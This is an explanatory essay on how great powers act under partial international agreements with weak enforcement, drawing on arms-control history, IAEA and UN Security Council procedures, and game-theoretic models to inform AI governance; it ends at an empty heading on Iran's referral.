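# How great powers behave in partial international AI agreements with weak enforcement

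## What is a partial agreement with weak enforcement?

An international agreement to restrain a weapon or technology is partial when it leaves out one or more states able to do what it restricts. Its enforcement is weak when no institution can penalize a violator without the consent of states that may have reason to refuse. Both conditions have long been present in arms control. They are also present in the agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that governments have reached since 2023, including those on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

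Both conditions matter most for great powers, meaning states strong enough to block or ignore collective action, which today are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. If a small state stays out of a treaty, the others usually carry on, and if it cheats, larger states can pressure it. Without a great power, a treaty may have little to restrain. A great power that joins often has a vote on whether to punish violators, including itself. It also tends to have a better outside option than other states, meaning it can do more alone or with allies when a collective decision fails.

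### Coverage, enforcement and legal force

An agreement's coverage and its enforcement vary independently. Almost every state, including the three great powers, has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. Yet *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, notes that the treaty has no formal process of inspection or verification. Verification means using inspections, data or technical means to check whether a state keeps its commitments. Governments with suspicions can do little more than consult one another. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to the treaty, and it took defectors to expose the programme.

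The European Union's AI Act has the opposite combination, with narrow membership and strong enforcement. It applies in 27 member states and leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier systems. But companies that break the Act face fines that rise with their worldwide annual turnover, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, and the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model without any member government's consent. The case is unusual because the Act is legislation, and it relies on courts and common institutions that EU members accepted long before anyone regulated AI. Its penalties also fall on companies that want to sell in Europe, not on foreign governments as such.

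Agreements also differ in legal force. A treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it, while a declaration only expresses intentions. A government that disregards a declaration breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has documented more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and the vast majority are non-binding, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

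Treaties bind states in stages. A government that signs one accepts a limited duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio explained in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep". Full duties begin only after the government ratifies the treaty, a formal consent that often needs a vote in parliament, and enough states have ratified for it to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and had one, the EU's, in October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* list. The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, required 18 ratifications, including at least three from a group of powerful states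 (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States).

Breaking a treaty's rules also differs from staying outside the treaty. A party that does what the treaty forbids commits a violation, and the other parties can hold it to account. A state that never joined commits no violation by doing the same thing, unless some other source of law binds it. The United States, for instance, has no obligations to the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include China and Russia, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Critics can call an outsider reckless, but they cannot start a compliance case against it.

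### When one outsider releases everyone

When some states stay outside an agreement, the states that joined may no longer be bound by it. In 1899 governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The text, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC), contains what lawyers call a general participation clause. Under this clause, the promise held only in a war between parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side.

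France and Germany were both parties to the declaration from 1900, so neither could lawfully fire gas shells in a war between the two of them alone. Britain did not join until 30 August 1907, the date of the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations signed at The Hague* (1907). If Britain had entered such a war in 1905, the promise would have lapsed for all the belligerents, and France and Germany could lawfully have gassed each other as well as Britain. Even after 1907 one major power, the United States, had not ratified, according to Fandom's *Hague Convention of 1907*, so a war would have had the same legal outcome if the United States had entered it.

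The clause had a sensible motive, since no general wanted to face an enemy's ally who could use gas while his own side could not. But the drafters released the parties from the ban against everyone, when they could have released them only against the outsider. The declaration had no inspectors or penalties, and a party could leave on a year's notice. It was therefore both partial and weakly enforced. Its scope was also narrow, because it covered only projectiles and so did not ban releasing gas from cylinders to drift on the wind.

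### The enforcement chain

An enforcement chain is the sequence of steps from monitoring to a finding of violation, referral, collective decision and penalty. The IAEA's chain is the best one to learn from because its steps are explicit and different people control each one. A state that wants to hide something or protect a friendly state can therefore obstruct enforcement at several steps.

**Monitoring.** Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. The treaty puts no such general duty on the five nuclear-armed states it recognises, which include all three great powers. Inspectors have broad rights of access to places, data and people, but in practice they depend on the host government to let them use those rights. In the IAEA (2026) resolution on Iran,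 for example, the Agency's Board complained that the country had not provided information and access that inspectors needed. Such obstruction makes it clear that something is wrong, but it can leave the seriousness of the problem in dispute.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether to make a finding of non-compliance by a simple majority of members present and voting. Of its 35 member states, 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each has one vote. A quorum is two-thirds of the Board, so 13 votes would carry a finding at a meeting of 24 with no abstentions. No great power can block a finding alone, but it can press other members to abstain or vote no.

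A government can also dispute the meaning of "non-compliance", which has no agreed definition, as John Carlson of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation showed in *IAEA safeguards* (2022). He reads it as a material breach of a safeguards agreement, including refusal to cooperate as well as the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A government may demand conclusive proof, but the system's designers knew inspectors could seldom supply it. The model safeguards agreement of 1972 therefore allows the IAEA's Board to act when the Agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Carlson suggests that the Board should apply the balance of probabilities, the usual test in international fact-finding.

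**Referral** means passing a suspected or established violation to a body that can order penalties, usually the UN Security Council. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report any non-compliance it finds to the Council, while the model safeguards agreement uses "may". Carlson's study of the negotiating history suggests that the drafters chose "may" to widen the Board's powers, so that it could report a state even without a definitive finding. But a government that prefers delay can still quote that word. The Statute also lacks a deadline, which is probably the bigger weakness. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 (UK government, 2025) but did not vote to refer the case until September 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

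The Agency has some penalties of its own. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the full membership can suspend a persistent violator's privileges by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. These penalties hurt only a state that values what the Agency supplies. For trade restrictions, asset freezes or force, the case has to go to the UN Security Council.

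**Collective decision.** Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council has 15 members, and all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, even if they are not party to the treaty that gave rise to the case. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States), so any of those five can veto it alone. Without a veto, blocking a decision takes seven members that do not vote yes. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* page explains that a permanent member may abstain on a resolution it dislikes but is willing to accept, and the resolution can still pass.

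The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so a single permanent member cannot normally keep a case off the agenda. It does not need to, because the Council can receive a report, discuss it and do nothing. When a draft resolution comes to a vote, a great power may act as patron and protect another state from penalties. It may also protect itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on decisions about peaceful settlement, but not on coercive measures under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force, so an accused permanent member can lawfully veto its own punishment.

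By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155, the United States 94, and the holders of China's seat 21. These totals understate the veto's effect because they leave out the "pocket veto", in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote or forces its sponsors to rewrite it. Outsiders can rarely document such threats. The General Assembly has often taken up blocked cases, but it can only make recommendations.

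Even after the UN Security Council votes for sanctions, each national government has to apply them through its own laws and customs officers, and report back to the UN. A reluctant great power can therefore accept a measure instead of vetoing it, while weakening its wording, scope, penalties or later application. Negotiators have also tried to get round the veto with snapback clauses, which restore earlier sanctions unless the Council votes to stop it, so that a veto cannot protect the violator.

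### Majority, veto and consensus

Many bodies decide by consensus, without the Board's majority voting or the Council's five vetoes. Under this rule, a decision passes unless a participating state formally objects. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, decides this way. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used the rule to block updates to the control lists. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated, also decide by consensus.

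The Board's vote to report Iran to the Council shows the difference. According to Al-Monitor (2026), it passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under a consensus rule, any one of them could have stopped it.

States may accept vetoes and consensus rules because great powers might otherwise stay out or refuse to comply. The League of Nations let any member of its Council block action, which led to gridlock, and it also struggled without the United States. The UN's founders responded to both problems by giving the right to block only to the strongest states, which would not have joined without it. In 1945 the sponsoring governments argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on duties to act because of decisions they had disagreed with. This argument has some merit. A majority can outvote a great power, but it can't easily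 make one send troops or close its banks to a client state, and the great power may leave.

Consensus can also weaken an agreement earlier, when governments write the rules. Each state can hold out for the removal of whatever it dislikes, so the text drifts towards what the least willing participant will accept. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, sees this danger in UN negotiations on AI, where the wish for broad agreement can produce lowest-common-denominator texts. Such an agreement may require so little that no state ever needs to veto its enforcement.

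The AI arrangements with wide coverage have so far had no penalties, and the only one with strong penalties covers a single region.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Broad but partial: the United States and China signed, Russia did not | None: a voluntary statement about shared risks (Wasil and colleagues) |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Near-universal: the UN's whole membership can take part in the Dialogue | None: no power to constrain states or companies (Chatham House) |
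| Council of Europe AI convention | Partial: 21 signatories, without China or Russia (Dutch Treaty Database) | Weak: once in force, a conference of parties that cannot impose sanctions (Portfolio) |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Partial: China and Russia are founders, the United States is not | None announced: the stated aims concern cooperation (Xinhua) |
| EU AI Act | Narrow: 27 states, though it reaches foreign companies that sell there | Strong: turnover-based fines on companies (Business Today) |

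## When does a great power gain from restraining itself or others?

A great power can usually leave an agreement or block its enforcement, so it complies only when it has its own reasons to. Scholars disagree about those reasons. Some think governments generally intend to keep their promises and fall short mainly by accident. Others think a government weighs what it could gain by cheating against what it would lose once its rivals noticed. Game theorists have expressed that calculation as a short formula, which suggests that agreements are hard to sustain for any technology that might give one state a decisive lead.

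### Do governments mean to comply?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case that states generally act in good faith on treaties. It treats a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, because nobody can count the occasions on which a state might have broken a treaty and did not. Iraq's record, for example, would have to include every year in which it did not invade Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, as well as its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

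They give several reasons for the assumption. Following a settled rule takes a bureaucracy less effort than recalculating its advantages every year. A state need not join a treaty that harms it, and long negotiations fit the text to the interests of the states it will bind. Officials also feel bound by law, and breaking a promise provokes more anger than the same act would without one. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty in force, the United States would have made some limited military response. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted such defences on both sides, would have damaged the whole relationship for years.

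On this account, states rarely violate treaties deliberately. They fall short because the wording is vague, because they lack money or expertise, or because the social and economic changes they promised take time. Great powers seldom lack the means to obey an arms treaty, so vague wording matters most for them, and both superpowers made use of it. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviets built the next one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters during building work, although it had promised not to deliberately conceal things from monitoring. In the 1980s a Pentagon legal unit cleared each test of space-based missile defences under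 rules kept secret from the Soviet Union.

Chayes and Chayes concede that deliberate probing is hard to reconcile with good faith, though they think both superpowers expected some of it. The examples still somewhat weaken their argument, because a government that always reads a vague clause in its own favour behaves much like one that calculates its advantage.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She finds about as many mistakes at their concerts as at concerts in a district that kept its funding, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that practice less choose easier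 music. Governments choose their treaties in much the same way, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little.

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a trade agreement, two states that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each can gain for a while by cheating. If the other side responds by suspending the agreement for two periods, that is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

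Superpower arms control fitted this pattern for most of the Cold War. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but it let the Soviet Union finish the launchers it was building and left both sides largely free to improve their weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

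Later treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, but had no provision for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues answer that such cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This explanation fits START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, better than the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles while the Soviet system was still in place.

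Their example of deliberate cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and total tonnage of large warships. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Ambiguity explains part of the American excess, since the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. The battleship *Yamato*, 95 per cent heavier than Japan announced, is a poor example because Japan had left the naval treaties before construction began. The United States missed most of the real Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about, so more inspectors would have solved only the problem of detection.

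Chayes and Chayes expect governments that doubt each other's compliance to settle for a looser, more general text, and Downs and colleagues expect shallow treaties wherever punishment is weak. On either view, one would expect early AI declarations to contain little that a great power could violate.

### How patient must a rival be?

The formula comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which, as Dai (2002) notes, has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In each round, two rival states choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each receives R. If both race, each receives P, which is worse. If only one races, it receives T, the best result, and its rival gets the worst. In a single round, a state always does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Over many rounds, each may hold back to avoid losing the other's restraint.

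The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low when leaders are impatient or doubt that the game will last. Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other cheating, after which both race for good, and suppose that cheating goes unseen for k rounds. A state that always holds back collects R in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in total. A cheat collects T for k rounds and P ever after, worth

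T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + Pδ^k/(1−δ)

Restraint pays at least as well when R ≥ T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The numerator is the extra payoff a cheater earns in each round before discovery, and the denominator is the fall from T to P afterwards. Fearon (1998) derived the equivalent condition for continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, with a detection lag in place of k.

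| Situation | T | R | P | k | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize, quick detection | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Modest prize, slow detection | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Modest prize, good outside option | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Huge prize, quick detection | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Huge prize, slow detection | 20 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Huge prize, ruinous race | 20 | 3 | −50 | 1 | 0.24 |

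If each round lasts a year, a government meets the threshold of 0.5 by valuing next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Most governments do, unless they expect a war or their own fall. If rivals need two years to notice cheating, the threshold rises to 0.71 for the same weapon. A government with a δ of 0.6 would hold back if its rivals could catch it within a year, but cheat if they needed two. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement hold without any new penalty.

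Setting T at 20 represents a technology that governments believe would give its first owner a decisive lead. The threshold is then 0.89, even when rivals notice within a year. If δ mainly reflects the chance that the contest will still be open next year, restraint fails when the yearly risk of the contest ending is just over one in ten. Halving the detection time to six months would lower the threshold to 0.80, but the agreement would still be fragile.

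If cheating gave a state a decisive lead, the patience needed to sustain restraint would be higher than 0.89. The formula assumes that a cheat falls back to P after discovery because its rivals catch up or retaliate. If the lead is permanent and the cheat expects at least R even after discovery, the fraction reaches 1 and no amount of patience is enough. Restraint then depends on whether rivals could still recover when they noticed the cheating.

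Fear of the race itself lowers the threshold instead. If governments believe that an unrestrained race would end in catastrophe for both sides, P might be −50, and the threshold drops to 0.24. Two governments may therefore disagree about restraining the same technology because one fears losing the race and the other fears that catastrophe.

For great powers, P also depends on how well they expect to do without an agreement. A state that expects to do well in an open race expects to lose less if an agreement collapses, so raising P from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.67.

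The model ignores reputation, so a state that cheats on missiles loses nothing in trade or in its alliances. Counting such losses would lower P and make restraint easier. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but the National Security Council staff, several departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA all help shape an American arms-control position. An election can change both δ and P. The United States sponsored the Law of the Sea negotiations, but more than ten years later a new administration found the result unacceptable.

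With more than two players, punishment is harder to target, because a state that abandons restraint to punish one cheat also threatens those who complied. A state outside the agreement may even gain the most from the others' restraint. The model also assumes no false alarms, though under a rule of permanent retaliation a single mistaken accusation would end the agreement. Real governments are often more forgiving, and they can reach agreements even when they are hostile to each other. A review of past cases in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

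### Settling the terms

Before two states can keep an agreement, they have to choose one, which Fearon models as a waiting contest. Both states prefer either of two possible deals to none, but each favours a different one and waits for the other to give in. Neither gets the benefits of a deal in the meantime. Fearon defines the more powerful state on an issue as the one that suffers less without an agreement. That state can hold out longer and tends to get its way. He also shows that it is less willing to abide by terms that disadvantage it, so the only enforceable deals may be those that favour the more powerful state.

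Leaders who care about the distant future can sustain stricter agreements, but they also have more reason to fight over the terms, since they will live with them for longer. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the expected delay before agreement grows without limit. But the delay need not be long. In one of Fearon's examples, each side loses five times as much per year from disagreement as it would gain per year from getting the better of the two deals, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the least efficient outcome, they settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

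Fearon's result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. If negotiators can choose any deal between the two, some models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long standoffs.

Fearon expects no serious bargaining where leaders think any deal would be unenforceable. They may discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague texts for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Scholars who study only serious negotiations will therefore find disputes over terms and little fear of cheating, because the deals that leaders thought unenforceable never reached that stage. Drezner (2000) tested Fearon's distinction between bargaining and enforcement problems on economic sanctions by groups of states and found that the problem was enforcement, as companies evaded the sanctions and governments backslid.

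Great powers also look for terms that restrain a rival more than themselves. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that successful agreements have served several of these aims at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced all three. A treaty can therefore satisfy both a government that wants to win the competition and one that wants to end it.

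### When inspection exposes the inspected

Inspection can expose cheating sooner, but governments often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. An agreement needs enough openness to give the monitoring state a high enough chance of catching a violation. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, the monitoring state will gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible when catching violations requires more openness than this risk allows.

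The repeated game gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose inspections cut the detection time from two rounds to one, but the knowledge gained from them raises T, the payoff from cheating, from 5 to 9. The minimum discount factor δ needed to sustain the agreement then rises from 0.71 to 0.75, so the agreement is slightly harder to keep than without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection could reveal compliance and nothing else, the two states could always find a deal, even if one of them could quickly build a decisive weapon. Inspectors would see the attempt at once, so the cheat would gain no more than in an open race, and a deal would save both sides the cost of racing. This result is more hopeful than that of the repeated game, where payoffs are fixed, because the states can also adjust the terms, offering more to the state that could arm in return for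 its restraint. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and reporters could see them under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on air and land forces required close inspection because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and armies could recall former conscripts. Britain refused such inspection, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its military stocks were. Its ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

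The superpowers also struggled to verify limits on missiles without exposing their own secrets. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded once satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. The INF Treaty covered small mobile missiles that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty let each side monitor far less. For example, a sensor at the gate of a Soviet plant could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

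Iraq is the most disputed of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it obstructed inspections until the American-led invasion in 2003. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid weapons work also guarded Saddam. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he resisted for his own safety, and recordings of his meetings support this. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave its leaders another reason to keep inspectors out.

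The problem worsens when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike, because inspectors have to see more to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that governments do not want to give up valuable civilian uses to limit military ones. Both difficulties are much greater for AI than for battleships.

### Why great powers restrain others

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the great powers keep their nuclear weapons while most other states promised never to acquire any. In return, the five recognised nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament but set no deadline. Restraining others in this way preserves a great power's freedom to act and its hold over its allies. American Affairs, a policy journal, quotes a 1992 US planning document which warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear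 weapons and move towards global competition with the United States.

But a great power that enforces such a rule alone takes a risk. If Washington pressed an ally to give up a nuclear programme, Moscow might court the offended ally while letting its own friends build weapons. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the NPT as a bargain between the superpowers to avoid this risk. Each restrained its own camp on the understanding that the other would do the same. They had to coerce only a few states, because most others complied voluntarily, believing that their neighbours would also stay without nuclear weapons. Both superpowers had already seen how new nuclear states could upset an alliance, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. Records of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty support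 this account.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017), gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany. He also points to the rough equality of the two arsenals, which pushed both sides towards a settlement in Europe. His explanation is compatible with the collusion theory, since rivals with a shared fear have a good reason to collude.

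Great powers resist some new nuclear states harder than others. In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), Matthew Kroenig tested two explanations against great-power policy from 1945 to 2000. The first is that governments oppose an enemy's bomb and tolerate a friend's. The second is that a great power resists more when it could send forces against the state, because it would lose that freedom once the state acquired nuclear weapons. A great power that could never have intervened there loses little. Kroenig found some support for both explanations, but more for the second.

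Nicholas Miller found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way. But once US laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a programme. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so counting only the sanctions actually imposed makes the policy look useless because it leaves out the states that were deterred.

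### Exceptions for friends and customers

The United States made an exception for Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help. In 1979 it cut off aid over Pakistan's enrichment programme. Soviet forces invaded neighbouring Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said the United States still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion, and Congress waived the law barring the aid.

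A 1985 law allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so every year until 1990, when Bush declined and most aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. The need for an ally can explain these reversals, but military reach cannot, because American forces could reach Pakistan about as easily in 1981 as in 1979.

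After the United States failed to prevent Pakistan, Israel and South Africa from getting nuclear weapons, it still pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested, according to Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work Maddux's reviewers discuss. Pakistan did not test until 1998. The reviewers accept that Washington did more than historians had thought, but one, Julia Macdonald, still thinks it was less tough on useful allies.

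India received its exception openly. It had never joined the NPT, and its first nuclear test in 1974 had prompted supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. From 1992 the group's guidelines barred most nuclear sales to any country the NPT did not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state, unless that country accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India refused, but in September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt it, after heavy American lobbying overcame resistance from Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others.

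India promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, tighten its export controls and maintain its moratorium on testing. Supporters argued that this brought more of its nuclear industry under inspection than isolation had. Critics replied that imported uranium for civilian reactors would free India's own supply for weapons, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had rewarded a state for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted a partner to balance China, and American, French and Russian companies wanted to sell reactors. Since India already had nuclear weapons, exempting it also did little to reduce the American military freedom that Kroenig's theory emphasises.

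China could have blocked India's exemption but did not. It had its own customer in Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the NPT. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had contracted to build a second power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma under an earlier agreement. In 2010 it confirmed that it would supply two more and claimed that the same agreement covered them. The United States objected that the new reactors needed an exemption like India's. China never asked for one, and the group had no way to punish it. The two reactors started up in 2016 and 2017 and operate under IAEA inspection. China has since built larger ones near Karachi.

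China's argument relied on the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe, though the argument always served China's commercial and strategic interests. After the exemption for India, Washington was also in a weak position to object. Each great power got an exception for its own partner, but nothing suggests they negotiated an exchange.

More such exceptions seem likely. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) expect American policy to have less influence over other states' nuclear decisions. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warned in a 2026 brief that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation on which the non-proliferation regime was built. If the NPT works as a bargain between rivals, this erosion is serious, because each rival will press its friends only while it expects the others to do the same.

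## What decides whether a violation is referred or blocked?

India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. When inspectors accuse a party to the treaty, a great power that wants to protect it can vote against a resolution on the IAEA's Board, bargain for a weaker text, or veto any penalty later in the UN Security Council.

### The Board's record

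*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reconstructs the Board's cases up to 2015 from resolutions, meeting records and interviews. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UNIDIR, 2020), by Olli Heinonen, the Agency's former head of inspections, covers the same cases. The Board meets in private, so some vote counts depend on what diplomats told reporters afterwards, as Naharnet, a Lebanese news site, noted of the 2011 vote on Syria. The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

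| Case | Board vote | Russia, China and the United States | Evidence | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | 31–1–3 | All for (the Soviet Union held Russia's seat) | Very strong: post-war inspections | Had already ordered disarmament; made further demands in August |
| Romania, June 1992 | No vote | No recorded positions | Very strong: Romania reported itself | Nothing; the Board had sent the case for information |
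| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Russia and United States for, China against | Strong: samples and satellite images | Mild resolution in May; no sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | Consensus | All accepted | Very strong: Libya confessed | Statement welcoming Libya's disarmament |
| Iran, September 2005 (finding) and February 2006 (referral) | 22–1–12, then 27–3–5 | Russia and China abstained, then for; United States for | Strong on concealment, disputed on weapons | Demands in July 2006, sanctions in December |
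| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Russia and China against, United States for | Good but indirect: "very likely" a reactor | Nothing |
| Iran, June 2025 (finding) and September 2026 (referral) | 19–3–11, then 23–3–8 | Russia and China against, United States for | Strong on past secret work, poor on current stocks | New penalties unlikely when the Board voted |

No great power tried to protect Iraq, Romania or Libya. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and the Council had ordered it to disarm three months before the Board found any violation. All five permanent members co-sponsored the Board's resolution, and Iraq, then a Board member, cast the only vote against. According to Findlay, the Council made the IAEA's Director General personally responsible for the inspections because the United States feared that Iraq's friends on the Board would interfere.

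Romania's new government reported that its predecessor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. Libya gave up a much more serious programme in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. The IAEA Board reported both cases to the UN Security Council "for information purposes", a category that the IAEA Statute does not mention. With the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind, Libya wanted an assurance that no Council member would treat the report as grounds for an attack.

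South Korea and Egypt are missing from the table because the Board never reported them to the Council. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium and separated plutonium, which their government said it had not known about. American officials disagreed about the case, and some did not want the Board to treat an important ally the way it treated Iran. Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the Agency's inspections at the time, thinks the Board followed the South Korean precedent in Egypt's case and also did not want to put Egypt in Iran's category. Leniency was defensible because both countries cooperated and the quantities were small. But Romania had also cooperated in a case involving a similar quantity, and the Board still informed the Council.

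North Korea was the first case to divide the great powers. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite images that pointed to a hidden store of nuclear waste, the first time the Agency had shared a government's intelligence with its members. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Council, with only China and Libya voting against. China said that dialogue would work better than pressure. Others thought China was shielding a neighbour and ally whose collapse it feared. The Council took more than a month to agree on a resolution, and Chinese opposition weakened the text from a demand for compliance to a request. The United States negotiated a freeze with North Korea in 1994, and the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

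### Iran: how a referral got through

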